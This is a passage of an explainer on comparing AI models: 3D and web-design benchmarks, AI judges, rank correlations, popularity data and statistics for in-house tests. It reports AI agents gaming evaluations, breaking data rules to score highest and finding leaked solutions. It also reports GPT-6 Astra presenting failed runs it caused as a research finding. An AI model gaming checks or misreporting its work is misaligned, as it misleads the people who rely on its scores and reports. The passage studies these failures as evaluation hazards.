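3DCodeBench showed that an automatic measure can rank models almost as voters do, but an average can hide mistakes about individual objects, which matter to a designer choosing between two drafts. Fang and colleagues tested this kind of choice with 150 pairs of results. Three people assessed each pair, and at least two of them agreed in 147 cases.

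The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, matched the human majority on 83% of pairs overall and 69% of the 70 pairs with similar scores. Two other judges, from Google and DeepSeek, matched it on 78% and 77% overall, and on 59% and 56% of the close pairs. The judges were therefore good at spotting a clear winner but much worse when the choice was hard, which is when a buyer would most want help.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted agreement. When people called a pair a tie, the judge was counted as agreeing only if it gave both results exactly the same score, which rarely happens on a fine scale. People may also have misjudged some pairs, since someone comparing two sofas by eye is unlikely to notice legs that are too short.

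This may be why the visual rating alone matched people more often (80%) than the list of requirements alone (73%). Another reason is that two results tie on the list when they meet exactly the same requirements. The combined score matched people more often than either part. But a judge that agrees more closely with people's first impressions isn't necessarily better for a buyer with strict requirements.

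The test also doesn't rule out bias in the judge. GPT-5.6 Terra is made by OpenAI, as are two of the top three models in BlenderWorld. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, drafted the lists of requirements and was also one of the models tested, although models from other companies reviewed its drafts. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, while all the others ran in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's seven-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is probably real, but some of it could come from these choices. Many of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose best model came fifth, so they at least didn't design the test to favour their employer.

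### When the harness matters more than the model

Harnesses can change people's preferences a great deal. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built one for 3D work in *3DCodeVerse*. A planning model first splits the request into parts and lists the requirements for the finished object. Several agents build the parts, and other code assembles them. The harness then measures the object for gaps and collisions, an AI judge inspects pictures of it from several sides, and another agent repairs any faults they find. After several rounds, the harness keeps the version with the best score.

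People compared the new harness's results with those of the same models in their usual harnesses, without knowing which was which. On 100 requests for 3D objects, they preferred the new harness in 69% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the model. For moving objects, scenes and graphics effects, the figure was 78% to 88%. The new harness also won 90% of comparisons against Claude Design, a design product from Anthropic, when both used Claude Opus 5.5.

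On Arena's scale, a win rate of 89% corresponds to a lead of about 363 points. In 3DCodeBench's votes, the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models was 364 points. The prompts and voters were different, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it indicates the size of the effect. Even a 69% win rate corresponds to about 139 points, far more than the gap between the leading models.

The harness also narrowed the gaps between models. An AI judge's score for 3D objects rose from 61 to 87 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 64 to 86 for GPT-6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5, which is much more expensive, scored 88. If those scores are sound, someone with this harness could use a cheap model and lose very little quality.

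These results call for caution, partly because the researchers designed both the harness and the comparison. The harness also repairs its work until it passes an AI judge's review, so it was partly built to score well with AI judges. The human votes are better evidence because people didn't take part in the repairs. Using several agents and rounds of repair also takes more computing than a single attempt, which accounts for part of the improvement.

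The finding seems to contradict 3DCodeBench, whose lead author also led this project. There, the companies' own coding agents raised the share of working scripts from 72% to nearly 100% but did not make the objects more similar to the references. This is probably because the agents could stop once Blender had produced an object, and they had no list of faults to look for. The image measure may also miss improvements that people care about, such as legs that now touch the seat. If so, it might not match voters as closely in judging whether a better harness helped as it did in 3DCodeBench.

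### The anatomy website with 2,234 parts

Most people first see a model's 3D work in a short online video. In late August 2026, users who said they had early access to OpenAI's next model posted a spaceship with engine noises, a castle with furnished rooms and a grand piano that played. 量子位's *“GPT-6”灰测demo刷屏！周四发布在即* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, relayed the excitement but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed that any of the work came from its model. The users said they had made some of the objects with single prompts, but viewers couldn't tell how many attempts the users had discarded or what else the model had been given.

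After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the most widely shared example was a human anatomy website where visitors could take a body apart layer by layer into muscles, bones, vessels and organs. According to *GPT-6爆火3D案例被扒出用了现成素材，这次我们真做了一个* (2026), from 爱范儿, another Chinese technology site, the post passed 32 million views, and people believed that the model had generated all 2,234 body parts in one go. Others then discovered that GPT-6 had arranged parts from an existing professional dataset into an interactive page.

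The viral site probably uses code from ashemag's *human-atlas*, a public GitHub project that offers an anatomy explorer with the same number of parts. The project's one-line description names the source of the parts, a collection called BodyParts3D. The misunderstanding may have grown as people shared the video without that description.

AnatomyTOOL's *About the Open 3D Model Project* traces the collection to a magnetic resonance imaging scan of a 22-year-old male volunteer. The BodyParts3D project marked out the structures in the scan one by one, and Japan's Database Center for Life Science published the result in 2008 under a licence that allows reuse. That release had 382 parts, so the website presumably uses a later, larger version.

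The website is still useful. It assembles thousands of parts into a page that works, and a teacher should prefer organs from a real body to ones a language model made up. But millions of people took the video as evidence of skill at 3D modelling, when what it demonstrated was interface building.

Much of the article that explained the mistake is a tutorial for Hyper3D, a commercial 3D generator. Its writers asked GPT-6 for a similar website twice, once with Hyper3D and once without. They found the version without it crude, with plain, single-coloured organs inside a transparent torso. That may fairly represent what GPT-6 does alone, but they showed only one result for each method, judged both themselves, and had a product to recommend. Their Hyper3D version had 46 selectable regions, so it didn't reproduce the original's detail either.

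GPT-6 Astra came first in BlenderWorld, confirming the general impression that it was good at 3D work. But ready-made parts complicate that benchmark too, because the agents could find and import existing 3D models from online libraries. About 13% of Grok 4.6's tool calls concerned such assets. Fang and colleagues plan to test AI models with and without access to these libraries. 3DCodeBench bans outside files, so it is the better guide to what an AI model can build from scratch, while BlenderWorld is the better guide to what it can deliver to a customer.

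Artificial Analysis also publishes a 3D showcase, which it sensibly says is not a benchmark. The showcase lets people see a model's style and typical faults, which an average score can't convey. But like a viral screenshot, it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

### What voters see of a web page

Interfaces have their own public rankings. Arena has one for web development, called WebDev and later Code, and a separate site, Design Arena, specialises in design. A visitor asks for something like a dentist's booking page, models build it, and the visitor votes blind on the working pages, as on Arena's text ranking.

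A visitor's vote is much closer to a designer's judgement than a script's check that a button exists. Visitors notice crowded text, clumsy animation or garish colours. They can also click on things, so a model may lose the vote if a menu doesn't open.

But the visitor decides how much to click and when to stop. Many faults don't appear on the first screen, or appear only on a phone, on a slow connection, or after someone types an apostrophe into the name field. A page can have a beautiful booking form that fails to save the appointment, and if the visitor votes before submitting the form, the vote won't reflect that failure.

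Some faults don't affect the voter. Suppose two models build sign-up forms that look identical. A sighted voter using a mouse would call it a tie. In one form, the code links the words "Email address" to the box beside them, so a screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind people, announces what to type there. In the other, the code doesn't link them, and a blind visitor may hear only "edit text".

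Voters may even reward poor accessibility. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, define the contrast between text and its background as

$$\text{contrast} = \frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05}$$

where $L_1$ is the brightness of the lighter colour and $L_2$ that of the darker one, from 0 for black to 1 for white. At the level that most organisations aim for, ordinary text needs a contrast of at least 4.5. Light grey text on white, a fashionable combination, can have a contrast of about 2.8. It may look elegant to a young voter with a good screen and be unreadable for an older customer outdoors. Software can calculate the contrast of every line on a page in a moment, so this is one quality that a simple script judges better than a crowd.

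Maintainability is harder to measure with either human votes or automatic scores. A page's code may repeat the same colour in 80 places or store it once, and the page looks the same either way. If the company changes its brand colour next year, the version with 80 copies will take more work to update. Someone has to read the code to judge this in advance, as METR's maintainers did with bug fixes, and voters on a design site seldom have a reason to.

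A design vote is therefore good evidence about first impressions. These may be most of what a client is paying for in a landing page that visitors see for ten seconds, but they are a small part of it in software that hospital staff will use all day.

### Automated judges of web pages

Researchers have also tried to replace these voters with AI models. *ArtifactsBench* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, has 1,825 tasks that include web pages, games and other visual programs. It runs each program and takes screenshots at several moments to capture animations and other changes. An AI judge then scores the screenshots and the code against a checklist written for the task. The resulting model ranking was 94.4% consistent with Arena's web-development ranking, and the judge agreed with human experts on more than 90% of pairs.

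*WebDevJudge* (2025) tested AI judges on pairs of web pages for which people had already chosen a winner. Some judges saw fixed views of the pages, while others were agents that could operate them. The judges fell well short of human experts. They failed to recognise that two different designs did the same job, misjudged whether a page could carry out a task, and showed bias.

The two results can be reconciled because ranking models is easier than choosing between two pages. Suppose people prefer model A's page to model B's on 60% of tasks, and a judge reverses the human verdict on one task in five, at random. The judge will pick A's page on 56% of tasks ($0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2$). Over 1,000 tasks, it will almost certainly rank A first, as people did. But someone who uses the judge to choose between two drafts will get the one people like less a fifth of the time.

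Averaging helps only if the mistakes are random. Suppose the same judge is again wrong on one task in five, but always in favour of B, perhaps because B's pages have more animation. It will prefer A on only 40% of tasks and rank B first, and adding tasks will only make that wrong ranking more certain. In both cases the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, so readers can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether a judge will rank models correctly. Its makers would also have to publish which models gained from its mistakes.

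## How closely the different rankings agree

To compare two whole rankings of models, researchers usually calculate a rank correlation. It is 1 if both rankings have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The most common version, Spearman's, uses the difference $d$ between a model's places in the two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

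where $n$ is the number of models. Suppose a benchmark ranks five models in the order A, B, C, D, E, and users rank them B, A, C, E, D. Every model except C has moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is $1 - 24/120$, or 0.8.

The formula weights every place equally. The correlation would be 0.9 whether users had swapped only A and B or only D and E. But someone looking for the best model cares whether A or B is better, and hardly cares about the order of D and E.

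Short rankings can also match by chance. There are 120 ways to rank five models, and 14 of them have a correlation of at least 0.7 with any given ranking. Two unrelated rankings of five models would therefore correlate at least this strongly about 12% of the time.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Epoch AI compared benchmarks in its database pair by pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two on coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. So a model's rank on one coding benchmark predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

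Some of these correlations are based on very little data, because Epoch AI required each pair to have only five models in common. The median of more than a hundred pairs is more stable than any single correlation, though the same few models appear in many of the pairs. Correlations between the benchmarks and Epoch AI's own index are higher, with a median of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96. This higher agreement is partly circular, because the index includes every one of these benchmarks.

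Epoch AI's comparison doesn't include votes. In 3DCodeBench, voters' scores had a correlation of 0.964 with an automatic measure. But its 12 models ranged from very weak to very good, which makes high agreement easier.

### One large component and a small one

If most benchmarks rank models alike, they may mostly be measuring the same thing. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, examined this using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

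The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive, and the twelve largest ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 and covered subjects as different as science questions, programming and competition mathematics. A model with a high score on this component is better at nearly every subject tested.

The second component was much smaller. Epoch AI compared it with components from random data of the same shape and found it only borderline significant. It had positive weights on benchmarks where a model works as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

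Some models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. For a Claude model, these five would probably include other Claude models, which could make the family look more uniform than it is.

The remaining components were small enough to be noise, but some may reflect real differences in skill. For example, a designer may care how well a model lays out a readable settings page. If only one benchmark in the collection tests that skill, differences in it will look much like noise because scores on the other benchmarks don't vary with them.

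Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that improving it helps everywhere. Or they may have separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI calls "Claudiness" weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics.

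Psychologists have long studied whether people who do well on one mental test also do well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyses 39 models as if they were people and 14 benchmarks as if they were mental tests. Krakauer points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A model that does a hundred things well may therefore lack a general ability if its developer had to train each skill separately.

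Whether models have one underlying ability or several separate ones matters most to buyers whose work is unlike any benchmark. A high index score should carry over to that work if there is one underlying ability, but if abilities are separate, it will carry over only where the developer happened to train for something similar.

### Why agreement is weaker among the best models

Some benchmarks correlate highly even though current models differ on them. Epoch AI says this is partly because the data cover such a wide range of models. Its data for METR's time horizons benchmark, for example, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order.

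Comparing Epoch AI's index with public votes gives the same result. The table pairs the index scores that Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October with Arena rankings from November. The figure for the weakest model comes from Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page.

| Model | Epoch AI's index | Place on Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 4th |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | Below 15th |
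| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 2nd |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 9th |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 132 | 260th |

Among the top four models in the table, the rank correlation is about −0.45, allowing for ties. Four models are far too few to conclude that voters and benchmarks generally rank models in opposite orders. Adding Llama 4 Maverick, an older model that is far behind on both lists, raises the correlation to about +0.32.

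Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Suppose the correlation between two sets of scores is $r$ across all models, and a buyer looks only at models whose spread of ability is a fraction $u$ of the full spread. The correlation among those models is then

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $u = 0.25$, this gives $0.225 / \sqrt{0.19 + 0.0506}$, or about 0.46. The formula assumes the scores follow a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. It applies to correlations between scores, but rank correlations shrink in much the same way.

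The scatter explains why the correlation falls so far. Suppose scores on both benchmarks have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.9. Predictions of a model's score on one benchmark from its score on the other will then typically be off by about 9 points ($20 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.81}$). An error of that size matters much more among leading models that differ by only 5 points than among models that differ by 20.

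If the scores follow bell curves, two rankings with a correlation of 0.9 will agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better about 86% of the time. At a correlation of 0.46, they will agree about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The spread in scores among leading models may be even less than a quarter of the spread among all models. In October, the top five on Epoch AI's index were within 3 points of each other, while Llama 4 Maverick is about 40 points behind the best model and still ranks 160th of 248. If the leading models' spread is only a tenth of the full spread, a correlation of 0.9 across all models falls to 0.20 among the leading ones.

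Some of the disagreement between two rankings about the leading models is due to chance, so low agreement there doesn't prove that the rankings measure different things. Even within one index, the scores Lee reported for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 later rose from 166 and 164 to 169 and 166, probably because new results had come in. Those changes are about as large as the gaps between the leaders.

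Harder tasks can spread the best models out again, as they did on the revised SWE-Bench Pro. Mantell and Stewart describe Epoch AI's benchmark based on the video game *Slay the Spire*, where the best models win more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest level, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none. The two OpenAI models are still too close to rank confidently, but both are clearly ahead of the rest.

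### Epoch AI's own work as a test

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score later that month. But Hong found that Astra averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, 17 percentage points below Fable.

In the October round of this test, which Mantell and Stewart describe, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that resembled its own regular work. These covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help.

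Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% in that round. Hong and colleagues stress that the models may have met mostly the easier items on the checklist, so the score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it.

A checklist of this kind can catch failures like one of GPT-6 Astra's. While running a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the limit on their answer length too low, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 also had failures, including a graph so crowded that it communicated very little, even though Epoch AI had supplied many examples of its house style.

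The November versions still had trouble with judgement. Hong found that in research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor.

Astra's lower score probably has a lot to do with this kind of work, which also requires a model to recognise what is worth doing. Mowshowitz also complains that Astra loses track of what the user wanted, and says most feedback on it has been negative. When Astra was released, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". METR's maintainers had also found large differences in code quality between models with similar test scores.

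But Astra is substantially ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPx, for which Kan and colleagues prepared 206 professional tasks with 14 specialised partners. We therefore can't conclude that Fable is better at professional work in general. Astra's gains on GDPx are concentrated in science-heavy fields, while much of Epoch AI's work involves explaining data to readers and deciding what to investigate.

The small number of tasks is another reason for caution. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, a 17-point gap would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the two models was less than about 25 points. A single task that one model did well on and the other did badly on could produce a difference of 50 points or more. The gap is suggestive, but a few different tasks might have made it much smaller or larger.

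The tasks and the standard also come from one employer, Epoch AI. Its staff know best what they would accept from a colleague, so the test is valid for Epoch AI. Another organisation might care less about house style and more about speed, or have work that is easier to specify.

Epoch AI also changes the test as models improve. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. This keeps the test difficult, but models that had mastered the task lose points, so scores from different rounds may not be comparable.

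### Popularity as evidence

A buyer who distrusts both scores and opinions might look at what other people use. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, publishes daily figures for how much text, measured in tokens, each popular model processes. The Stochastic Parrot's *Smartest isn't most used* (2026) compared these figures with Artificial Analysis' index for 26 models over 30 days in October and early November. The original plan was to test Arena's scores, but they could not be downloaded in bulk.

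The automated analysis found no clear relationship between index score and traffic. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest index score, 58.4, and came fifth in traffic with 27 trillion tokens. GPT-6 Astra was second on the index and twentieth in traffic. The most used model, GLM-5.3-Flash, processed 55 trillion tokens but scored 27.8 on the index, below the group's median.

The best estimate was about 14% less traffic for a model with a 10-point higher index score. But the 95% interval runs from 50% less to 49% more, so the data are compatible with a substantial effect in either direction. The rank correlation was −0.13, also well within the range expected by chance.

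The published results are at least consistent with each other. The slope, its margin of error and the number of models together imply that index scores account for 1.3% of the variation in traffic, the same figure The Stochastic Parrot gives. This check could not catch a mistake in the downloaded data, such as a score attached to the wrong version of a model.

The index scores and traffic figures also differ in which effort settings they cover. The index score for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from its maximum effort setting, and the lowest score in the group, 17.4, comes from Kimi K3 at low effort. The traffic figures presumably include customers who use other settings. Kimi K3 ranked tenth in traffic, which is less surprising if many of its customers run it at higher effort.

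A weaker model might be popular because it is cheap. A company that sorts a million emails a day may pick the cheapest model that does the job well enough. In the OpenRouter data, a model that cost twice as much had about 30% less traffic at the same index score, although with 26 models this could be chance too. Accounting for price did not reveal a link between index scores and traffic.

Speed can matter more than quality in an application where someone is waiting for each answer. A company that has built its software around one model may also stay with it because switching would mean testing everything again. Token counts also don't measure the number of users. One large automated system can generate more traffic than thousands of programmers, and a wordy model processes more tokens than a concise one for the same job.

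The choice of models may also hide a real relationship. Ten of the 36 OpenRouter models that Artificial Analysis had scored never made the daily top 50, so they dropped out of the comparison. If developers adopt a model only when it is very good or very cheap, the popular models will include excellent expensive ones and mediocre cheap ones, but no mediocre expensive ones. Quality could then strongly affect whether a model becomes popular and still show no connection with traffic among the popular models.

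OpenRouter's figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and companies that buy access from the developer. GPT-6 Astra could be twentieth on OpenRouter and still have far more users elsewhere. GLM-5.3-Flash's traffic suggests it is good enough for a lot of work at its price and speed, but not that its users would choose it over Claude Opus 5.5 if both cost the same.

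## How to make a comparison that others can rely on

A team that finds no published ranking close to its own work can run its own comparison. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends starting with five to ten tasks that the team's developers do every day. That is enough to identify a model that fails at most of them, but telling two good models apart takes dozens or hundreds of tasks. A few precautions make the result much more trustworthy, and most of them take little effort.

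### Choosing tasks and writing the rules

The choice of tasks can decide which model wins. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on GDPx but lost to it on Epoch AI's own work. Someone who makes up test tasks from memory will probably think of unusual jobs, or jobs that a favourite model once did well. Drawing tasks at random from a log of finished work, such as closed bug reports or old design requests, removes that bias.

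Microsoft advises against tasks that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, since they don't show which model is better. Leaving them out saves money but exaggerates the gap between models. If model A beats model B by 10 percentage points on the remaining tasks, and those make up half of a team's work, the gap across all the work is only 5 points. A team that filters its tasks should record how many it left out.

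Finished work also comes with a solution, which an agent may find. Rajendhran, of the software company Superconductor, describes a benchmark the company built from its own programmers' past code changes. The agents were supposed to see only a description of each change. During an audit, one solution looked suspicious, and when Superconductor hid the past solutions, one agent fell from eighth place to sixteenth. Superconductor sells such benchmarks to other teams, but the result fits what happened on SWE-Bench Pro when testers blocked GitHub.

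The team should set rules for what counts as a success and what disqualifies an answer before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise, a grader who likes one answer can decide afterwards that its strengths were the ones that mattered.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, show why testers need to check how a score was achieved. They had coding agents improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and scored each program on flights the agents had never seen. The rules barred the agents from, among other things, training the program on a file meant only for checking progress. Ten of 312 runs broke the data rules, and those ten included the seven highest scores, so a tester who looked only at scores would have picked a run that broke the rules. Without those ten runs, the best score dropped from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing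 and 1 is perfect.

Recording the configuration prevents people from mistaking a difference in setup for a difference between models. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka list the exact version of every agent (Claude Code 2.1.268, for instance), the time limits and the dates. They note that they did not set a reasoning effort level, so each model used its default. They acknowledge that the companies hosting the models could have changed the software behind a model's name at any time, which no customer can prevent.

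The harness can have a large effect on results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Lewis (2026) in which changing how one harness managed the model's context raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. In their own study, the same model cost about 8 cents a run in one harness and $1.86 in another for the same job, at list prices. Most of that gap came from how much of the input the host could reuse from earlier requests instead of processing it again.

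### Repeating the runs

Running each model several times on each task reduces the effect of luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested twelve combinations of model, harness and settings, running each ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran each model once could therefore publish a two-point improvement that was due only to luck. At a typical level of variation, it takes about nine full runs of each system to confirm a two-point gain and about 36 to confirm a one-point gain.

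Fixing the settings doesn't remove this variation. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most probable next token, but small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can still change the choice. In two such runs on the same Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

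Scores on long tasks can vary even more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reset the software to the same state before every run. A Qwen model still scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 in another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

Repeated runs also measure consistency, which may matter as much to a buyer as the average. In one harness, Mistral's Devstral 2 solved an average of 63.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 76.2% at least once but only 49.1% every time. A programmer who can recognise and discard bad attempts will get better results than the 63.5% average. The 49.1% figure is more relevant to a company that runs the model unattended every night.

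### Grading

If people grade the answers, a colleague or a short script should first give the answers neutral names and randomize their order for each task. Arena's voters tend to prefer the answer on the left, so randomizing the order removes a known bias. The evidence for hiding the models' names is weaker, but doing so takes almost no effort.

Two people should grade some of the same answers independently, to show how much the verdict depends on the grader. Mixing in human work from the log, as METR did in its study of maintainers, also helps show how strict the graders are.

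Grading takes most of the time. Itzhak and colleagues had graduate students check their AI judges. The students needed about an hour for 12 comparisons, which the researchers had chosen because they were easier than most. At that pace, 360 comparisons would take one person 30 hours.

An AI judge is much faster, but Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on its scores, because doing so too often finds differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly, probably because such a judge makes few random errors, so even a slight but consistent preference for one model looks statistically certain.

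Arawjo's remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the same answers and use their verdicts to correct the judge's result. Suppose a judge picks model A in 240 of 400 comparisons, or 60%. In a random sample of 50 that people also grade, the judge picks A 31 times and people pick A 26 times, so the judge overstates A's share by 10 percentage points. Subtracting that from 60% gives a corrected share of 50%, a tie.

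The correction has its own margin of error. If the judge and the people disagreed on 9 of the 50 comparisons, the corrected share could be about 12 points too high or too low. More human verdicts would narrow this margin, but more verdicts from the judge would hardly help. Arawjo also considers a judge too poor to use if the square of its correlation with human scores is below 0.2, and hardly worth using if it is below 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63).

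### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a model to write the database queries its analysts use to answer requests such as "sales by region last quarter". It picks 120 old requests at random. Models A and B each get three attempts at every request, with the same harness and settings. A script marks a query as correct if it returns the figures that the analyst delivered at the time. An analyst then checks every request on which all six attempts failed, in case the old figures were wrong.

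Model A succeeds in 252 of its 360 attempts (70%) and model B in 218 (61%). For a paired comparison, the company counts how many of the three attempts each model got right on each request.

| Result | Requests | Ahead by 3 | Ahead by 2 | Ahead by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A succeeds more often | 39 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| B succeeds more often | 23 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Tie | 58 | – | – | – |

A's average lead is 9.4 percentage points. Its margin of error depends on how much the lead varies from one request to the next. Here, the standard deviation of the 120 differences is about 45 points, so the margin is

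$$1.96 \times \frac{45}{\sqrt{120}} \approx 8 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 1 to 18 points. Treating the 360 attempts as independent would give a narrower interval, from 2.5 to 16 points. Miller (2024) warns against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, because three attempts at the same request are not three separate pieces of evidence about the company's work.

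Even the wider interval may be slightly too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that the usual formula underestimates uncertainty in small tests. With 100 tasks, a single model's 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. A cruder check on the company's result ignores ties and the size of each lead. By that check, two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 39 to 23 about 6% of the time. So A is probably better, but the company shouldn't be certain.

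The usual formula for the margin of error can be useless for very small tests. If a model gets 20 answers out of 20 right, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives a range of 84% to 100%. Arawjo's free software does not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15 tasks.

The company also has to consider cost. Suppose A costs $1 more per request, and each failure takes an analyst 20 minutes to fix, which costs $20. A's lead of 9.4 points saves $1.89 in analysts' time per request, or 89 cents after subtracting A's extra cost. Across the confidence interval, the result ranges from a loss of 73 cents to a gain of $2.50 per request. If the company handles 50 requests a month, choosing A by mistake would probably cost it less than $40 a month. Another week of testing would cost more than that, so the company should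 choose A and stop testing.

Another company might reasonably choose B on the same evidence. If a failure costs it only $5 to fix, even an 18-point lead would save less than the extra dollar that A costs.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

A team can estimate the size of test it needs before it starts. Miller's formula for the number of tasks, with one attempt per model, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, v}{\delta^2}$$

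where $\delta$ is the gap the team wants to detect and $v$ is the variance of the difference between the models on a single task. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The number 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real gap of that size four times out of five.

Suppose A succeeds 70% of the time and B 60%, and whether A succeeds on a task is independent of whether B does. Then $v$ is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4$, or 0.45, and the formula gives about 354 tasks. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired successes and failures, needs about 360. If B succeeds only 40% of the time, the gap triples and the number of tasks falls to roughly an eighth, about 40 by the formula and 45 for McNemar's test.

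A paired comparison needs fewer tasks than an unpaired one because both models tend to fail the same difficult tasks. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 180 tasks are enough to detect a difference between success rates of 70% and 60%. The smaller number is enough only if both models do the same tasks and the team compares their results task by task.

The tasks also have to be reasonably independent. Ten bug reports about one faulty module may be one test repeated ten times. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the margin of error on a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage.

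*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a quick way to estimate the uncertainty in a published benchmark comparison. When two models have each attempted every task once, the standard error of the gap between their pass rates is usually close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is one model's pass rate and $n$ is the number of tasks. At 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points could easily be luck.

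### Why repeated runs can't replace more tasks

More attempts reduce the luck within each task, but they don't make the chosen tasks more representative. Miller separates these two sources of error in the variance of the measured gap:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(T + \frac{R_A + R_B}{K}\right)$$

Here $T$ is how much the true gap varies between tasks, $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the random variation in each model's attempts, and $K$ is the number of attempts per task. Raising $K$ shrinks only the second term, while raising $n$ shrinks both.

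In one of Miller's examples, the smallest gap between two models that a 198-task test can reliably detect is 13.2 points when each model attempts each task once. Ten attempts per task lower this to 7.5 points, and unlimited attempts would lower it only to 6.6. Spreading the same 1,980 attempts per model over 1,980 different tasks would lower it to 4.2.

Repeating runs is still worthwhile when tasks are scarce. Wang found that when a tester compares two models task by task, random variation between attempts at the same task usually causes more error than the choice of tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, the gap between two models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison. Pairing the results by task and averaging many attempts reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

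A single task is the extreme case. On the flight-delay task, comparing three runs of each combination of agent and model put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that a reliable ranking would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Even that many runs would show only which combination is better at improving this one program.

An average over too few tasks can hide the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on average across a family of tasks, and by 0.300 on one of them. Anyone with per-task results can check whether a lead disappears when its most favourable task is removed. In the database example, removing any one request would change A's lead by less than a point.

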